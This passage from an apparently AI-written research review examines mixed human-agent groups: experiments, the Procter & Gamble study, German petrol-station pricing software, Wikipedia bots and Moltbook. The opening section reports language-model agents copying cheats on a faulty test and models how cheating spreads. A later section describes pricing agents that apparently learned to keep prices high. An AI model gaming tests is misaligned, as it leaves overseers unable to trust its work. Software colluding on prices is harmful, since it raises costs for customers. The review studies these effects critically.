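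The other studies included only agents, so applying their findings to mixed groups is an inference. The share of agents in a group could, for example, affect how cheating spreads. Suppose that 44% of agents copy a cheat after seeing one, and that people never do. In a network where everyone has six neighbours, a new cheater has five besides the one it copied. If a share s of the members are agents, each new cheater leads to about 5 × s × 0.44 = 2.2s more. The number of new cheaters grows when 2.2s is greater than 1, which happens when agents make up more than about 45% of the group.

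In Vaid's networks, agents that could copy a cheat filled about 75% of the places, which gives 1.65, and cheating did grow. The threshold is approximate, because agents saw their neighbours' work several times and neighbours often share neighbours in clustered networks. It also depends heavily on the model and the problem. But it suggests that a mixed group could seem safe while agents are a minority and then change quickly as more join, even though no agent changes how it behaves towards any given neighbour.

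People who only do honest work may not do much to keep agents from cheating. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they said nothing. Agents might take the same warning more seriously if a person posted it, or they might ignore it.

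It is just as uncertain whether a human safety lead would work as well as an agent. A person may be better at recognising a harm that all the agents missed, since copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. But the lead in the sepsis task had to check the work of seven other programmers and could edit any of their files. A person doing this at the agents' pace would quickly become the kind of bottleneck that Hemmatian and colleagues describe.

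## Evidence from workplaces, markets and online platforms

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, and many paid people only a few dollars. Field studies cover companies, markets and websites where people have careers or money at stake, thousands of people and agents take part, and effects have months or years to develop. But researchers have less control in these settings. They do not randomly assign pricing software to petrol stations, for example, and they often cannot tell which participants are agents.

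### A human or an AI partner for the same job

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or a language-model agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. The pairs made 11,024 advertisements, and Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of them on the social network X, where they appeared nearly 5 million times. The participants were paid online volunteers, so this is a field study only in the sense that the advertisements were shown to a real audience.

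People who worked with an agent each submitted 50% more advertisements than people who worked with another person. The totals imply about 5.8 advertisements per person with an agent and about 3.9 per person in a human pair, or about 7.7 per human pair. A company with a fixed number of staff would therefore get more advertisements from human-agent pairs, even though each human pair produced more than each human-agent pair.

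It also isn't clear how much the agents contributed, because no participants worked alone. In human pairs, both people had to confirm every submission, which takes time however good the partner is. If a person working alone would also have submitted 5.8 advertisements, the whole difference would come from not having to agree with another person.

A separate group of people rated the advertisements from 1 to 7. Those made by human-agent pairs scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 lower for images, and raters were equally likely to say they would click. The human-agent advertisements were also more alike, as might be expected when 1,258 people all worked with the same model. Mixing people and agents increased variety in the story-writing networks, but there they rewrote each other's stories over many rounds.

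On X, advertisements from human-agent pairs and human pairs did about equally well. Each extra rating point for text was associated with a click rate 0.007 percentage points higher, against an average of about 0.15%. The human-agent pairs' higher text ratings would therefore raise the click rate by only about 0.002 percentage points. Better images made clicks slightly cheaper, which favoured the human pairs. The differences that raters noticed were apparently too small to matter much to an advertiser.

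People working with an agent sent 62% more messages than people working with another person. The share of messages about the task was 25% higher, and the share of social and emotional messages was 18% lower. Because people sent more messages overall, the number of social and emotional ones was probably still about a third higher (1.62 × 0.82 = 1.33). People also left more of the writing to an agent, which produced 58% of the text, compared with an average of 50% for a human partner.

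Ju and Aral didn't tell participants what their partner was, but 94.5% of those with an agent counted as having recognised it, by a lenient measure that included people who chose the midpoint of the scale. Those who recognised the agent sent a larger share of task messages and delegated more, which would fit the attitude explanation. But only about 70 people failed to recognise it, and people who know AI well may be better at both spotting it and using it. Assigning partner labels at random would separate the effect of recognising an agent from the effect of knowing AI well.

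Studies of pairs can compare human-human and human-agent work cleanly because each pair contains only one type of interaction. They can't show how one type of interaction affects the other, or what happens when a group has several agents.

### Replacing a colleague at a consumer-goods company

*The Cybernetic Teammate* includes people working alone, a condition missing from Ju and Aral's experiment. In 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 791 Procter & Gamble employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. The employees spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

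| Condition | Interaction types | Quality compared with one person alone (standard deviations) | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | none | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | human-human | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | human-agent | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | human-human, human-agent | +0.39 | 15.0% |

On this task, one person with AI produced work of about the same average quality as two people without it. The reported standard errors imply a difference of between −0.1 and 0.35 standard deviations, so the person with AI was probably not much worse than the pair and may have been clearly better.

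Working with both a colleague and AI raised quality little more than working with AI alone (0.39 compared with 0.37). Giving AI to an existing pair raised quality by about 0.15, which was not statistically significant. The colleague and the chatbot may therefore have supplied much the same thing, probably knowledge from the other department (R&D or commercial). When people worked alone without AI, R&D staff proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared when they had AI.

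A human partner may still have helped with judgement. Everyone began with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people who used AI. The AI users still had better proposals because their initial ideas were better. Pairs with AI also produced the most proposals in the top 10%, but their lead over people working alone with AI fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the evidence for their lead over pairs without AI was weaker (p = 0.19).

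The proposals written with AI were roughly 900 words long, compared with about 400 for those written without it, and evaluators may have favored them for their length. The researchers respond that longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI. But those proposals were mostly much shorter, so they provide little evidence about the effect of an extra 500 words. The initial ideas are stronger evidence against this explanation, since they were short and already better with AI.

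People who used AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than people who didn't, whereas people in the laboratory teams felt less attached when they had AI teammates. But the chatbot only answered prompts, so it was closer to a tool than a teammate, and it didn't replace anyone's colleague. The employees had also signed up partly to learn about AI, so those who didn't get to use it may have found the day duller.

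Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School during the study, and one of the researchers had previously worked for the company as a paid consultant. A larger limitation is that most of the partners barely knew each other and worked together for only one day. If a company replaced such pairs for years, its commercial and R&D staff might no longer know whom to ask when the chatbot was wrong. A one-day workshop could not detect that effect.

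### Petrol stations that both use pricing software

Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study pricing software, which became widely available there in 2017. The software learns from past prices and sales, according to a summary of the work by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023). Its developers say that most of their customers let it set prices without human intervention. It is therefore a trained policy operating in a group of a few competing sellers.

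An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), compared markets with two stations in the same postcode area:

| Stations that adopted software | Interaction between the price setters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | human-human | baseline |
| One | human-agent | no change |
| Both | agent-agent | +3.2 cents per litre (about 38%) |

A station's margin is the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price. The software affected margins only where agents competed with other agents. If it simply made each station better at predicting demand, it should also have had a smaller effect in markets with one adopter and benefited stations with no competitors. The result is therefore hard to explain by adding up what each agent does alone.

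The likely mechanism is that fast reactions make price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €100 a day. One cuts its price by a cent and wins 500 litres a day from the other. If the rival takes a day to notice, the first station earns 1,500 × €0.09 = €135 that day. After the rival matches the cut, both earn €90 a day. But if the rival matches within minutes, the first station's daily profit falls almost immediately from €100 to €90, so it is better off keeping its original price.

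The draft's results fit this account. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins began to increase only about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the software needed time to learn not to undercut.

For the sellers, this is successful coordination, since both earn more by keeping prices high. But their customers pay more. Where both stations had adopted, average prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. Most of the laboratory games had no outsiders, so better coordination benefited everyone involved. In a market, measuring outcomes only for group members can mean counting harm to everyone else as a success.

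The biggest weakness is that nobody observed which stations had the software. The researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, and the details changed between versions of the work:

| | 2021 draft | 2023 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of adoption | Number of price changes, their size, speed of response to rivals | Number of price changes, speed of response to rivals, response to oil prices, response to weather |
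| Stations classed as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average rise in margins after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every station adopted | about 38% | almost 40% |

In both versions, a station counted as an adopter if at least two signs changed within four weeks. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gives the last figure as 30%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the published article shows the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station had adopted.

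The method is also partly circular because it treats fast responses as one sign of adoption, so the adopters it identifies will tend to respond quickly. This circularity can't explain why they matched only price cuts, or why margins took a year to rise.

Stations that expect higher margins may also be more likely to buy pricing software. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether each station would, because a decision at headquarters shouldn't depend on one station's circumstances. This works only if headquarters changed nothing else at the same time. A brand that introduced the software along with a less aggressive pricing policy would produce similar results.

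The data also don't show whether rival stations bought the same software. If they did, one supplier could in effect be setting both stations' prices, and their two agents would be closer to a single agent. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out. They also point out that most competition laws target explicit communication between sellers, so software that learns on its own to keep prices high may be legal.

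In laboratory markets that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, however, algorithms also encouraged collusion when they dealt with people. The lack of change with only one adopter may therefore be specific to petrol, or to software that was still learning.

According to the same review, high-frequency trading algorithms usually make share prices in financial markets more accurate and less volatile over short periods. But they also create a different risk, because they react to the same public information in similar ways and their trades are therefore more closely correlated than people's. When US share prices suddenly plunged in the "flash crash" of 2010, the algorithms made the fall worse, though they did not start it. Agents also acted alike in the agent-only experiment, where nine of them saw the same record and nearly all chose the same server.

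### Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits

Wikipedia's editors can revert, or undo, each other's changes. A 2017 study led by Milena Tsvetkova found that the site's maintenance bots had reverted one another for years, which looked like fighting. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker replied that most of these reverts were routine maintenance.

Suppose one bot adds a link from an English article to its German version. The German article later gets a new title, so a second bot removes the broken link. After someone restores the old title, the first bot adds the link again. Each bot has reverted the other, although both did what their owners wanted and the encyclopaedia stayed correct.

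In a later review, Tsvetkova, who led the original study, and colleagues accept much the same reading. They describe the encounters as mostly accidental and say that some reflect disagreements between the bots' human owners. An interaction between agents can therefore be an indirect conflict between people. Researchers have to read the edits and know what each bot is for to recognize this, because counting reverts won't reveal it.

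When a bot enforces a rule against them, Wikipedia editors mostly dispute the rule rather than the penalty, which suggests that they too see the bot as an extension of the person who runs it. Their attitudes are therefore harder to interpret than those in a laboratory game with an anonymous bot, because apparent hostility to a bot may be hostility to its owner.

ClueBot NG is a bot that removes vandalism from Wikipedia. During an outage, other bots, people with semi-automatic tools and people editing by hand still removed the vandalism, but more slowly. A site that relied on many copies of one agent would probably have coped less well.

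However, volunteers may not stay to act as a backup. On Zooniverse, where members of the public help classify scientific images, people and machines together found candidate supernovae more effectively than either did alone, but combining them also made volunteers less likely to continue. An experiment that measured only accuracy over one session would not have detected this effect.

### Moltbook and its hidden humans

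Wikipedia's bots interacted with each other more reciprocally than its human editors did. Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in January 2026 and where only agents are supposed to post, shows the opposite pattern.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers nine days in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Half of the posts that received comments got their first within 16 seconds, but few turned into conversations. About 89% of comments replied directly to a post, and no thread went deeper than four levels. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.

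Whether 4.1% reciprocity is low depends on the comparison. If the same number of interactions had linked agents at random, about 0.02% would have been reciprocated, although a few very active agents could account for much of the difference. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that reciprocity among agents that seemed to run autonomously was 23 times lower than in human social networks. But human networks vary a lot, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that many social-media networks are used mainly to spread information and also have limited reciprocity.

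The site's design may explain much of the pattern. The standard software for Moltbook agents has each agent check the site at intervals of four hours or more. Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents came from seeing a new post, rather than from mentions or direct messages. An agent that mostly reads the newest posts is unlikely to notice a comment on something it wrote earlier. People who visited a forum this way would probably also miss replies and seem unsociable.

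Several other studies found similar patterns. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes engagement as fast but shallow, with a lot of templated and duplicated text, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists further studies that found few mutual exchanges. Much of this research covers the same first few weeks of one site, so the findings are not fully independent.

A more basic problem is that many of the "agents" on Moltbook may have been people, the reverse of most mixed-group experiments, in which researchers hid agents among people. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop, while *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) recommends treating it as a hybrid of humans and AI. The second view has better support. Li cites security researchers who found that about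 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that a person could post directly as any agent. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during American and European business hours, and that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts.

Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents that posted autonomously from those prompted by people. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours give about 1.44. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

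These percentages are rough at best, because the method could mistake many autonomous agents for human-influenced ones. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time would score about 0.71, outside the autonomous range, even with no human involved. The site also shut down for 44 hours during the study. If the shutdown counted as one of the gaps between posts, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the rest of the fourteen days would score just over 1.

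In Li's main check, irregular posters returned first after the shutdown, when owners had to log their agents in again by hand. This supports the method, since owners who were already paying attention would act sooner. Another check was less successful, because signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language, were unrelated to the timing scores. Li concludes that the text signs and timing scores measure different kinds of human influence, but the result is equally consistent with one of them being a poor measure.

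Human involvement affects some findings more than others. Li traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including an invented religion and manifestos against humanity, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent, so they are poor evidence of what agents do without human direction. The low reciprocity is more believable, because Li also found it among agents that posted on a regular schedule. Even those agents had owners who wrote their instructions, and stronger evidence would require records of what each owner told their agent to do and when.
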